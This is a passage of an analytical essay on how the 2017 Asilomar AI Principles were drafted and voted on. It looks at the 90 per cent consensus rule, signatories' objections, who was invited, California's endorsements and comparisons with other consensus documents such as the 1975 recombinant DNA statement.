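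Havens also wanted to strengthen the principle by extending it to manufacturers and other organisations. He said that engineers often receive a blueprint and an order to build it, and that if they have moral reservations they can only blow the whistle or quit.

### Principle 18 and the call for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition included armed quadcopters that search for people who meet set criteria, but excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all targeting decisions. The letter warned that these weapons would become cheap and common because they need no rare materials, and would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. It concluded that an arms race "should be prevented by a ban on offensive autonomous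 weapons beyond meaningful human control".

According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), FLI helped organise the letter. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had already signed it when Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced it at a conference in Buenos Aires.

Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It keeps the letter's aim but drops the ban and the phrase "meaningful human control". It is broader in one respect, because it is not limited to offensive weapons. But it covers only arms races, so a country that built a large arsenal of autonomous weapons when no rival was building one would violate the letter's proposed ban but arguably not principle 18.

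Principle 16 does not fill this gap. It requires humans to choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions, and a commander who lets a weapon pick its own targets has made that choice.

Some signatories noticed the problem. Dan Weld told FLI that principle 18 had no "operational form". An arms race takes at least two participants, so each can blame the other and insist that its own new weapons are only more accurate. Bart Selman told Conn that whether a race can be avoided may be a much harder question than whether it should be. He thought the principle's main value was getting countries to discuss the subject. In FLI's post about the drafting, Walsh described the arms race as already under way, which, if true, meant the word "avoided" was out of date when FLI published it.

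The computer scientist and humanities scholar Rehbein, in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, blamed the 90 per cent rule for the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that it let a minority of about 10 per cent block one. Rehbein wanted such weapons to be permitted only if 90 per cent of people supported them. The article appeared in the journal of FIfF, a German association of computer professionals that campaigns for peace and social responsibility.

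This explanation is plausible, but Rehbein gave no evidence that anyone had put a ban to the vote. He also went too far in concluding that the signatories apparently had nothing against such weapons. Walsh, who signed the principles, had helped announce the 2015 letter. FLI kept campaigning against them and, as Bartosch and colleagues acknowledge, presented a film about their dangers at United Nations talks in November 2017. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Tegmark was still criticising governments for failing to act in November 2026, when UN talks ended with only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

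Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced the wording through the final night of those talks. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference was gone. No comparable series of drafts is available for Asilomar's principle 18.

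The difference between the letter and the principle could have arisen without anybody weakening a draft. People who opposed a ban could decline to sign the letter, so its organisers could make a strong demand and still collect thousands of names. At Asilomar, their opposition would count against a principle calling for a ban. Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that the participants included people from the US government and the UN. An official might feel free to oppose an arms race but not to endorse a ban. FLI may also have seen no need to repeat a demand it had already published.

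### Principle 19 and its opposed supporters

Principle 19 opens with "There being no consensus" and advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". It is unusual for a list based on agreement to include a statement that the attendees disagreed.

Read literally, the principle counts equally against assuming that AI will stall below human level and against assuming that it will go far beyond that level. Selman took it this way, telling Conn that it seemed wrong to assume either that superhuman AI would arrive or that machine intelligence had some limit. He recalled earlier periods of exciting progress that had not continued.

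Weld accepted the sentence because, as a scientist, he opposed strong or unjustified assumptions about anything. But he objected to the hint that superhuman AI was close. He told FLI that a number of people at the meeting believed it was, and he thought this belief distracted from more urgent problems. He worried more about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people, than about a system deciding by itself to kill people.

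Yampolskiy told Conn that researchers in cryptography and complexity theory plan for the worst case, so those working on AI safety should assume that AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for it. If they turned out to be wrong, he said, they would still be in great shape. This kind of conclusion worried Weld because preparing for superintelligence takes time and attention away from problems that he expected much sooner.

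Assuming maximal capability arguably goes against Principle 19, which advises avoiding strong assumptions about upper limits. Yampolskiy could reply that he was proposing a rule for planning, not a forecast. A cryptographer can prepare for a very powerful attacker without believing that one exists. The principle does not distinguish between planning and forecasting, which helps explain how both men could sign it.

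Readers outside the conference interpreted the principle in other ways. Gizmodo summarised it as a warning never to underestimate superintelligence, which leaves out the other half of Selman's reading. Bartosch and colleagues thought the principle avoided setting "red lines" for AI development. They confused limits on what AI will be able to do with limits on what people should allow. Someone who accepts principle 19 could want red lines because nobody knows how capable AI will become.

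There is no sign that a stronger version of principle 19 existed, so it would be wrong to count it as softened. But it does show that a principle can score highly even when its supporters disagree about what to do. If it had told researchers to make superintelligence their priority, it would probably have lost Weld's support, and if it had put near-term harms first, it might have lost Yampolskiy's. The published sentence includes only their shared view of the evidence, not their views on what people should do. This wording did not guarantee success, since "Consciousness caution" began with the same words and failed.

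### Signatories' objections to other words

Patrick Lin broadly agreed with principle 1, but he told Conn that "beneficial" means different things to different people and that an action rarely benefits everybody. If developers may harm some people to help many more, the principle depends on consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. Lin saw the same assumption in principle 14's phrase "as many people as possible". He objected that consequentialism could justify torturing a small group if it made the wider community happier overall, and that rights and duties don't fit easily into such calculations. The list is not purely consequentialist, since principle 11 mentions rights, but it gives no guidance for cases where respecting a right would reduce the total benefit.

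Havens liked "beneficial" for much the same reason Lin distrusted it. He told Conn that the word makes people define what they mean and who is supposed to benefit.

Lin also objected to the word "commensurate" in principle 21. He asked Conn whether the effort should match the probability of a disaster, the damage it would do or the expected utility, which combines the two. The principle's phrase "expected impact" partly resolves this, since it most naturally means probability multiplied by damage. Lin distrusted that calculation when the damage is enormous and the probability tiny.

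His example was a risk to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001 per cent. A planner who counts only the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 gets an expected loss of 75 lives, which would hardly dominate anyone's plans. A planner who also counts 10 quadrillion possible future people, an invented figure, gets an expected loss of 100 million lives. Both are following principle 21, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than a million.

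Weld and Yampolskiy disagreed about this principle too. Weld told FLI that he was happy to endorse it but uneasy about its implication that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. Yampolskiy told Conn that nothing could be more important than avoiding human extinction. Both could accept the word "commensurate" because each could use his own estimate of the risk.

Rossi proposed extending principle 10 to systems that work closely with people, which would have made it stronger. She argued in FLI's post that a person and a machine should be a real team, even when the person makes the final decision, so the person needs to be sure that the system works with their values. Her version would cover a tool that advises a doctor on treatment, which the published one probably does not. Walsh wanted to delete "highly" for a similar reason. At least two signatories would therefore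 have accepted a stronger principle, though it is not known whether anyone insisted on the narrower one.

The wording of principle 12 is narrower than one of its supporters seems to have thought. Guruduth Banavar of IBM told FLI that AI creates a "persona" of each individual, including personality traits and emotional make-up, and that he wanted to control how this happens. But principle 12 gives people rights over "the data they generate". Bartosch and colleagues pointed out that this leaves out data others collect about a person and new information AI produces by combining sources. The persona Banavar described is mostly this new information.

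### The German critiques

Rehbein also co-wrote the German policy paper with seven others, so the paper and his article are not independent criticisms. They share several arguments and some phrases.

Their most direct criticism of a qualifier concerns principle 13. Rehbein argued that, by forbidding AI to curtail liberty "unreasonably", the signatories had accepted that it may do so in other cases. In a democracy, he wrote, only courts may restrict such freedoms, and only under strict conditions. He noted that the English word "unreasonably" could mean irrationally, inappropriately or excessively.

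A rule that relies on the word "reasonable" can still be strong if judges interpret it. The US Constitution prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures", and judges have developed detailed rules about what that means. No judge interprets the Asilomar principles, so in practice a developer can decide what is reasonable.

Bartosch and colleagues went through most of the list in this way, and many of their objections concern undefined terms. On principle 23, they observed that both a woman's right to have an abortion and the protection of unborn life from conception have more than a billion supporters. Either could count as a widely shared ideal. On principle 20, they asked who decides how much care is appropriate, and whether anyone may accept a profound change to life on Earth without compelling reasons.

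Other objections concern the principles' assumptions about the world, and stronger verbs would not have answered them. Principles 4 and 5 assume that researchers are free to cooperate, but Bartosch and colleagues argued that people who put openness before their employer's profits or national security could lose their jobs or go to prison. Principle 5 also refers to safety standards that did not yet exist. Principle 3 recommends a "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers, as if they were equals, but in a democracy legislators set the goals and the state can punish violations.

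The German paper's comments on two principles count against the idea that the drafting weakened everything. The paper calls principle 7 contradictory because some errors of learning systems will remain inexplicable, which suggests that the principle demands too much. It also finds the wording of principle 22 appropriate, but calls it regrettable that the principle does not consider a complete ban on strong AI.

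They judged the Asilomar principles against the European Union's precautionary principle, which they took to require protective measures before a possible danger is certain. Like Rehbein, they wanted to require 90 per cent approval for developing or using a technology, rather than for regulating it. The Asilomar principles could fall short of that standard without ever having been stronger. FLI called its conference "Beneficial AI", and a list of prohibitions was never the obvious result. The German authors still called the principles an excellent starting point for discussion.

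### The defence of open wording

Aguirre hoped for many interpretations of "beneficial intelligence" and thought vagueness was a strength at this early stage. He told Gizmodo that he mainly wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools at all, instead of just making them "better, stronger, and faster". On this view, a precise definition in 2017 might have excluded people who shared the general aim, or committed the field to a mistake before anybody understood the technology well enough to notice it.

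Selman similarly told Conn that researchers should bring privacy and inequality to public attention, but that policy-makers and the public would ultimately have to decide what to do about them. A detailed principle could have pre-empted that decision.

Leaving a word open is useful in this way only if somebody later makes it more precise. Havens agreed with principle 4's call for cooperation, trust and transparency, but he told Conn that the next sentence should explain how to achieve them. The Asilomar list includes no such explanation, and its limiting words have not changed.

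Lin defended norms without legal force by citing the landmine treaty. He told Gizmodo that breaking such a strong norm would bring global condemnation, with severe political and economic consequences. But the landmine norm prohibits a particular weapon, and other countries can tell when somebody has used one. Lin's example therefore shows only that a clear norm can work without legal force. Violations of Principle 18 are much harder to identify, because governments can disagree about whether a race exists and who started it.

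### Weakness from the vote and weakness from the genre

General wording is also common in lists of principles that nobody put to a 90 per cent vote, such as the Partnership on AI's tenets. Havens gave Conn another example, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must not harm a human. Most people agree with it until somebody mentions a robot that performs surgery. The rule is wrong in some cases unless it includes exceptions, which make it longer.

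As Weld told FLI, the Asilomar list is so general that many of its principles would still hold if "artificial intelligence" were replaced with "biotechnology" or "pesticides". The same is probably true of any list of 23 single sentences about a whole technology.

FLI may have chosen the 90 per cent threshold after seeing the scores, in which case nobody reworded a principle to reach it. Rehbein quotes a fuller version of the sentence in which Tegmark wrote that consensus had "allowed us to set a high bar". The sentence is not in FLI's present post, but Rehbein cites the post at its January 2017 address, so he very likely took it from the original version. This strengthens the case that the scores came first. Breakout groups may still have toned down sentences to win broad support, and the rule may have removed a strong version of a principle while keeping a weaker one.

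Principles 21 to 23 are the best evidence that some strong demands survived the high bar for inclusion. Two of them use "must". Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures", which goes beyond anything the White House report proposed, and principle 23 would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Lin told Conn that principle 23 might be the most ambitious on the list.

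Attendees may have found it easier to accept strict rules for AI systems that did not yet exist than for those already in development. In January 2017, no laboratory had a system like those in principles 22 and 23, so supporting these principles restricted no current product. The principle on autonomous weapons has much milder wording, and Bartosch and colleagues listed six countries that were already developing such weapons in 2018. But FLI wrote the first list and was especially concerned about advanced AI, so the difference in wording may predate the voting.

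The brevity expected of a list of principles cannot explain why principle 18 lacks a ban. It is the shortest on the list at ten words, and adding the letter's phrase about a ban would have brought it to 21, still fewer than the 29 in principle 22. Brevity also doesn't explain the condition in principle 6, which made the sentence longer. In both cases somebody chose weaker wording or left out stronger wording that was available. That could have been the organisers, a breakout group or the voters.

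## Whose agreement did the 90 per cent measure?

The 90 per cent is a share of the people who attended Asilomar at FLI's invitation and answered the final survey. It supports claims about "the AI community" only as far as those people resembled the wider field. They came from an unusual range of professions, but most were American or European, and about a quarter had received FLI grants, helped to organise the event or paid for it.

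### Why the invitations matter

Nobody could have drawn a random sample of the AI community, because the field has no membership list. Lin told Conn that anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer, whether they graduated from Oxford or never finished high school. Even so, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk praised "the AI community" for its leadership in drafting and supporting the principles.

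An invited group can give a misleading percentage even if everyone in it votes honestly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 per cent of all AI researchers would reject a principle on superintelligence. An organiser who mostly invites people interested in the long-term future may end up with a group in which only 8 per cent reject it. The principle passes with 92 per cent, although only 70 per cent of the field supports it. Inviting more people of the same kind would not correct the error.

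The choice of guests probably made little difference to principle 6, since almost any group would support safe AI systems. It could have mattered much more for the principles on advanced AI. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker described a postdoc who hid an interest in the subject from a professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest. If the subject was still taboo in ordinary departments, people at Asilomar were probably more comfortable with it than their colleagues at home. But the postdoc and the professor privately agreed, so an anonymous survey of the whole field might have found more support than expected.

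### Who was at Asilomar

The 156 people Conn names in the photograph caption include not only computer scientists but also the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke on a policy panel with officials from a US intelligence research agency and a UN institute on crime. Alexander shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector.

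Industry was well represented. The programme for the main conference lists 51 speakers and panellists, 16 of them with a company affiliation. Half of those 16 worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. Two more speakers came from OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Speakers are an imperfect guide to the whole group, because organisers tend to put famous people on stage, but the caption gives no affiliations.

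The caption doesn't give countries either. According to Alexander, the attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans, some with good connections to their governments. They realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, and Alexander asked any who read the blog to get in touch. Baidu is the only Chinese organisation in the programme. In particular, near-unanimity among Americans and Europeans on principle 18, that countries should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, is weak evidence of what researchers in China or Russia would accept.

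Many attendees also had ties to FLI. At the workshop just before the conference, 25 FLI grant winners gave talks, and Conn names all of them among those at Asilomar. The nine local organisers, two other members of the scientific committee and three individual sponsors (Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Alexander Tamas) make the total 39, exactly a quarter of the 156. The figure may be higher, because some grant winners may have attended without giving a talk.

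These ties do not show that anyone voted as FLI wished. Francesca Rossi had an FLI grant and still asked for a broader principle 10. But people who apply for money to study AI safety already believe that the work is worth funding, and principle 2 is a call for more such funding. At least 25 of the eligible voters had already benefited from it, so the principle's high score is less surprising than it would be from a random group of researchers.

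The group included people who did not share FLI's concerns. Alexander noted that many of the prestigious researchers there were publicly sceptical of superintelligence. If 150 people voted, 16 objectors were enough to block a principle, yet principles 19 to 23 all passed. Either fewer than 16 sceptics voted, or some of them found the wording acceptable. The second explanation is at least partly right, because Dan Weld supported principle 19 while worrying about what it implied.

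### Blue and Hogan's critique

The communication scholars Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan object to the whole procedure, arguing that FLI copied a flawed model from the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where about 140 invited scientists, mostly molecular biologists, discussed the risks of their own research. In their view, that model lets the people who develop a technology decide which risks deserve discussion, and leaves the public and regulators to react. They argue that FLI's version also promoted longtermism, shut out the public and strengthened industry's control over AI policy.

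Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major priority now. Blue and Hogan think FLI's interest in it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racism, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. Unlike the 1975 scientists, who had discussed laboratory hazards they understood, FLI's guests discussed speculative dangers from systems that did not exist.

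This charge has some support, since most of the principles on advanced AI probably came from FLI or people close to it. But Blue and Hogan exaggerate how much of the conference concerned the distant future. They write that much of it centred on whether innovation was permissible, how to circumvent regulation and the inevitability of superintelligence. Superintelligence took up one afternoon of the programme, and no session title mentions avoiding regulation. They also claim that the principles assume AI will become superintelligent, which is hard to reconcile with principle 19's statement that there is no consensus.

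Their second charge, about public participation, is well founded. FLI describes its conferences as "invite-only". It did invite public comment after the list was finished, and in November 2017 it interviewed Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe, who had criticised the principles in the Guardian, for its podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies*. The podcast covered, among other things, how the public could have a say in the future of technology, but it came too late to change the principles.

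On industry, Blue and Hogan cite Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the 1975 effort. Berg wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. Blue and Hogan also describe a follow-up meeting in 2000, where participants, including several of the original organisers, concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to govern themselves. AI was already a commercial field in 2017, so the objection applies to it at least as strongly.

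The voting rule gave companies more power than their numbers suggest. If 150 people voted, the 16 company speakers could have blocked any principle if all 16 objected. There is no evidence that they voted together, and they worked for competing firms. No company appears among FLI's sponsors, though Musk ran companies with a financial interest in AI.

### The absent critics

Blue and Hogan list six prominent scholars of AI ethics as absent from both the conference and the signatories: Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Meredith Whittaker and Safiya Noble. They are wrong about Whittaker, whom Conn's caption places at Asilomar. Kate Crawford, another researcher there, spoke on the panel on AI and law, and Blue and Hogan cite her later work on the harms of AI. They also list Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute as absent, but it did not exist until 2021.

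A bigger mistake is their figure of over 1,000 attendees, when IIIM counted 150. They may have confused attendees with signatories. The correct number helps their case, because it means an even smaller group settled the text than they thought.

Correcting the list of absentees does not answer the complaint behind it, because a few critics among 150 people could neither pass a principle nor block one. Even if the other five had come and voted with Whittaker and Crawford, they would have had only seven of the 16 votes needed to block a principle.

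An invitation also let people make proposals, which may have mattered more than a vote, since one persuasive person in a breakout group could win support for a new idea. Hibbard, a guest at FLI's 2015 conference but not at Asilomar, thought that he and two like-minded colleagues had missed this chance to argue for transparency. Their three votes would hardly have changed any result, and the proposal might have failed, but the attendees could at least have considered it.

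### The case for FLI's choice of guests

Anthony Aguirre told Gizmodo that FLI hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders" while relying on the knowledge of developers "who really understand what systems are being developed". Some principles need that knowledge, because whether engineers can verify a system's safety or discover why it failed is partly a technical question. A group without engineers could easily have asked for something impossible.

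Technical knowledge is less helpful for deciding how to share wealth or which liberties to protect. Lin gave a different reason for involving developers, saying that people who create a technology are morally responsible for its effects and should not leave the ethics to lawyers and philosophers. That is a good reason for developers to take part, but it doesn't justify giving them more influence than the people their systems affect.

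Lin was also impressed by the mix of fields, and told Conn that Asilomar was very different from other AI conferences he had attended. He thought that AI draws on so many disciplines that a full discussion needs all of them. This is a fair defence of the discussion, which benefits from having one good economist and one good lawyer in the room, but the percentage who agreed with a principle depends on how many people came from each field. If FLI had invited twice as many economists and half as many computer scientists, some scores might have been different, even with an equally diverse group.

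The mix of professions at Asilomar makes it less likely that the agreement reflected the habits of a single profession, as it might have if only computer scientists had voted. A principle that every lawyer or every economist there disliked would have lost a noticeable share of the vote.

### Voting and signing

Thousands of people who were not at Asilomar signed the principles after the vote. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counted over 1,500 signatures by 31 January 2017. FLI's page gives a total of 5,720 by June 2023, including 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers.

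Signing was a different act from voting:

| | Final survey | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could take part | People FLI had invited | Anyone |
| What they judged | Each version of each principle | The finished list |
| Effect on the text | Could remove a principle or a version of it | None |
| Record of disagreement | Votes against, which FLI has not published | None |

People who disliked the principles could decline to sign them, as Hibbard did. FLI has no way of knowing how many readers declined, so nobody can calculate what percentage of readers the 5,720 signatures represent.

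Signatories also had to endorse all 23 principles together, although support for each one does not imply support for the whole list. A signatory might have been enthusiastic about every principle, or have felt strongly about two and been indifferent to the rest. Lin signed because he thought the principles were headed in the right direction, though he expected that clarifying them would take work.

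A signature is in some ways a stronger commitment than a vote because it is public. The signatures show that the principles appealed to many people outside the conference, including Stephen Hawking. But fewer than a third of the signatories were AI or robotics researchers, so the number of signatures is an even weaker measure of opinion in the field than the survey was.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later used a method better suited to measuring wider opinion when it surveyed 1,004 likely US voters for its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), asking them about pairs of opposing statements on AI. A survey like this can at least estimate the views of a defined population, if the sample is good. FLI did no comparable survey of AI researchers about the 23 principles.

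### California's resolution

In August 2018, California's legislators adopted a resolution supporting the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for related public policy. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), nobody in either chamber voted against it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the resolution created no legal duties, but called the principles "the most widely adopted effort of their kind".

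The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) gives a very short history of the list, saying that AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers "met in Asilomar" and that the principles were "the result of their collaboration". It does not mention FLI, the invitations, the surveys or the 90 per cent rule. A legislator relying on it would not have learned that one organisation had chosen the participants and written the first list.

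The resolution also described the signatories in grander terms. FLI's page listed 1,200 "AI/Robotics researchers", while the resolution cited more than 1,200 of "the world's leading AI researchers", though anyone in the field could sign. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman behind the resolution, told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed. They had signed as individuals, without committing their companies to anything.

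Another assembly member, Josh Hoover, proposed a nearly identical resolution in 2023. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), describes all 3,923 signatories who were not AI researchers as "leaders in government, industry, and academia". According to the committee's analysis for members, the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, a subject none of the 23 mentions. The Assembly passed the resolution 74 to 0 on a calendar for uncontroversial measures, but it failed in the Senate after going to the judiciary committee.

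The legislators could fairly have written that about 150 invited experts had discussed the principles, that each principle had at least 90 per cent support in a survey of that group, and that thousands of people had since signed. The 2018 vote also gave the principles the approval of elected representatives, which the conference had not done. This slightly weakens Blue and Hogan's objection about democracy, though the legislators approved a finished text without changing any of the principles.

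The organisers of another conference at Asilomar, held in April 2026, were more careful about whose agreement they claimed. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states that the conference's secretariat adopted its seven principles "on the basis of deliberations" among more than 100 experts. By this wording, the experts took part in the discussion, but only the secretariat is responsible for the text.

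### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute used the principles again in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

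Near the start, FLI quoted principle 20, on planning for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", from what it called "the widely-endorsed Asilomar AI Principles". It then claimed such planning was not happening, because laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", and proposed the pause as a remedy.

"Widely-endorsed" is a fair description of a list with thousands of signatures, and FLI did not write that the whole AI community had agreed. But the endorsement covers only the first step of the argument, because nobody at Asilomar voted on whether laboratories were being careful enough in 2023 or whether a pause would help. Someone could accept principle 20 and think that better testing was the commensurate response, or that the laboratories were already doing enough. FLI could fairly claim that nearly everyone in the 2017 survey had supported the standard it was now applying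 to the laboratories, but it still had to make the case that they fell short and that a pause was the right remedy.

Blue and Hogan see the letter as a continuation of the Asilomar model, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* did cite the 1975 meeting as a precedent for halting research. They argue that the letter left industry in charge and gave society only a "chance to adapt". The letter did call on laboratories to help write the safety rules for the pause, but it also called for independent audits, liability for harm and new regulators, and said that decisions about AI's future "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". None of these demands appears in the 23 principles, so FLI could not claim the Asilomar vote as support for them.

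## Would another way of drafting have produced a different list?

A different procedure would probably have produced a different list, but lowering the 90 per cent bar alone might not have made the list much stronger. At least two other groups have agreed almost unanimously on far more demanding texts. In 1975, scientists at Asilomar accepted detailed restrictions on their own experiments with four or five votes against. In January 2026, about 90 people at an FLI meeting backed a prohibition on superintelligence and criminal penalties for some company executives, and every position on their list had at least 94 per cent support. Both groups differed from FLI's 2017 guests in who they were and what they stood to lose by agreeing.

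### Five other procedures

Five documents give some idea of the alternatives. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set safety conditions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The Montréal Declaration on responsible AI came out of a public consultation, which the Université de Montréal describes in *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), Song, Xue and colleagues listed the research they thought most urgent. Berke and colleagues published the 2026 Asilomar principles on AI in nuclear and biological security. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is a single sentence that people can sign.

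| Document | Who held the pen | Who could object | Threshold | What became of dissent | How specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI's 23 principles, 2017 | FLI, with attendees' suggestions | Invited attendees | 90 per cent for each principle | Votes against could remove a principle; FLI has not published them | General sentences |
| Recombinant DNA statement, 1975 | Five organisers, after working groups had written papers | Invited scientists | None stated; a show of hands | Open debate, amendments, a few opponents outvoted | Safety rules for each type of experiment |
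| Montréal Declaration, 2018 | A university working group | Over 500 citizens, experts and others | None known | Not known | Ten principles |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | A planning committee of eight | More than 100 conference participants | "Broad consensus", undefined | Several rounds of revision, with no list of rejected ideas | Detailed on research, silent on policy |
| Nuclear and biological principles, 2026 | The conference secretariat, as far as is known | More than 100 experts | None stated | Not known | Seven principles, with some prohibitions |
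| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | FLI | Nobody, once FLI had fixed the text | None | Opponents did not sign | One demand with two conditions |

These documents differ in subject, date and authorship as well as in procedure. One text may be stricter because its subject is narrower, or because it followed eight more years of progress in AI, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the 90 per cent rule. It can show whether any text has combined broad agreement with specific wording, and in what circumstances.

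### Who held the pen

In at least five of the six cases, including Montréal, the most open of them, a small group wrote the first text and everyone else reacted to it. The Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* says the public deliberations started from a preliminary declaration built around seven values. Testimony to Canadian legislators on openparliament.ca describes the group behind it as academics from philosophy, law, medicine, computer science and other fields. Yoshua Bengio, who had been at Asilomar, was one of them.

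Montréal's participants had much more time than FLI's. The university reports 15 workshops over three months, while the figure in the testimony is more than 20 events over eight months, probably on a broader definition. At Asilomar, the breakout groups had six hours at most. The Montréal text also grew. It began with seven values, and *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (greentfrapp, 2019) lists ten principles. Citizens may not have added three ideas, because the working group could have split or regrouped the original values. But FLI's procedure had a built-in tendency to shorten the list, which a consultation with no known threshold lacks.

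The Singapore process was more like FLI's and involved some of the same people. Max Tegmark sat on the planning committee and helped coordinate the writing. The committee drew on existing reports, as FLI had, and sent a draft to everyone due to attend. But Song and colleagues name their sources, which include the International AI Safety Report and research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Readers can therefore check which ideas the committee left out, which they can't do with FLI's first list. The participants came from 11 countries and included researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas FLI's guests in 2017 had realised they lacked contacts in China.

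### What became of dissent

The disagreements at the 1975 meeting are by far the best documented. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a working group on animal viruses whose report would have let most experiments go ahead under existing guidelines from the US National Cancer Institute. One member, Andrew Lewis, refused to sign and attached a minority report in which he asked that such experiments wait for safer vectors (the viruses or loops of DNA that carry new genes into a cell). A day later the group issued a new, unanimous report that endorsed biological as well as physical containment.

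The final statement also moved towards Lewis's position. It allowed researchers to put virus DNA into bacteria only with vectors and hosts of "demonstrably restricted growth capabilities outside the laboratory", with an exception for purified segments known not to cause cancer. Fredrickson does not credit Lewis with the change, and other participants also wanted caution. Still, a lone objector had a chance to make the text stricter by arguing in public, whereas an objector in FLI's final survey could only help to remove a version that the organisers had already written.

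The 1975 organisers wrote their provisional statement overnight and handed it out on the last morning. Paul Berg, who chaired the session, wanted to reach consensus informally, but participants pushed for votes on particular points. Just before lunch Berg called a vote on the whole statement. The geneticist Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Fredrickson names five opponents, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

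Nobody seems to have counted the votes in favour. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues put the number of participants at 155, including 21 from the news media, in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. If the other 134 all voted, five opponents would be less than 4 per cent, and the statement would have passed a 90 per cent rule. It might have done worse if people had voted on each sentence separately, because someone who disliked one safety rule could still accept the whole statement for the sake of the rest. FLI's principle-by-principle survey did not allow this.

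Berg and colleagues also disclosed that they had omitted section 5 of the provisional statement, because the participants had not discussed it and because it mainly suited American institutions. They still thought a way of monitoring compliance would be useful, so they put a possible model in an appendix. They also proposed that the National Academy of Sciences keep the tapes of the discussions. FLI has published no comparable explanation for any proposal it dropped in 2017.

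At Singapore, disagreements led to revisions of the document. Song and colleagues tried to include topics suggested by researchers in universities, industry and civil society. A long research agenda has room for topics that only some people care about, so nobody has to vote them off. Song and colleagues also defined each disputed term for the purposes of the document, without claiming that their definitions were better than anyone else's. FLI sought agreement differently in 2017, leaving words such as "beneficial" undefined. Defining terms works better in a long document than in a list of single sentences.

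The secretariat of the 2026 Asilomar conference avoided the problem by adopting the principles itself, so readers cannot tell how many experts disagreed with any of them.

### How specific the texts are

Each of the five documents has a phrase close to one of the 2017 principles.

| Document | Phrase | Nearest 2017 principle | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA statement | "a commensurate scale of containment" | 21: efforts "commensurate with their expected impact" | The 1975 text supplies the scale |
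| Montréal Declaration, as the university describes its aim | "the well-being of all people" | 14: "as many people as possible" | Montréal's aim leaves nobody out |
| Singapore Consensus | "areas of mutual interest" | 5: teams should "actively cooperate" | Singapore names things that rivals could share |
| Nuclear and biological principles | AI "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons" | 16: humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" | The 2026 text rules out one kind of delegation |
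| Statement on Superintelligence | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | 23: only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" | The 2025 text forbids development until others agree |

The first pair shows the gap most clearly, because both texts depend on the word "commensurate". The 1975 statement defined four levels of containment and assigned types of experiment to them, while Principle 21 has no levels and no examples. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and used safety cabinets that burned or filtered the exhaust air. The statement also listed experiments that scientists should put off altogether, including any with genes for toxins and any that grew more than 10 litres of culture able to make a harmful product.

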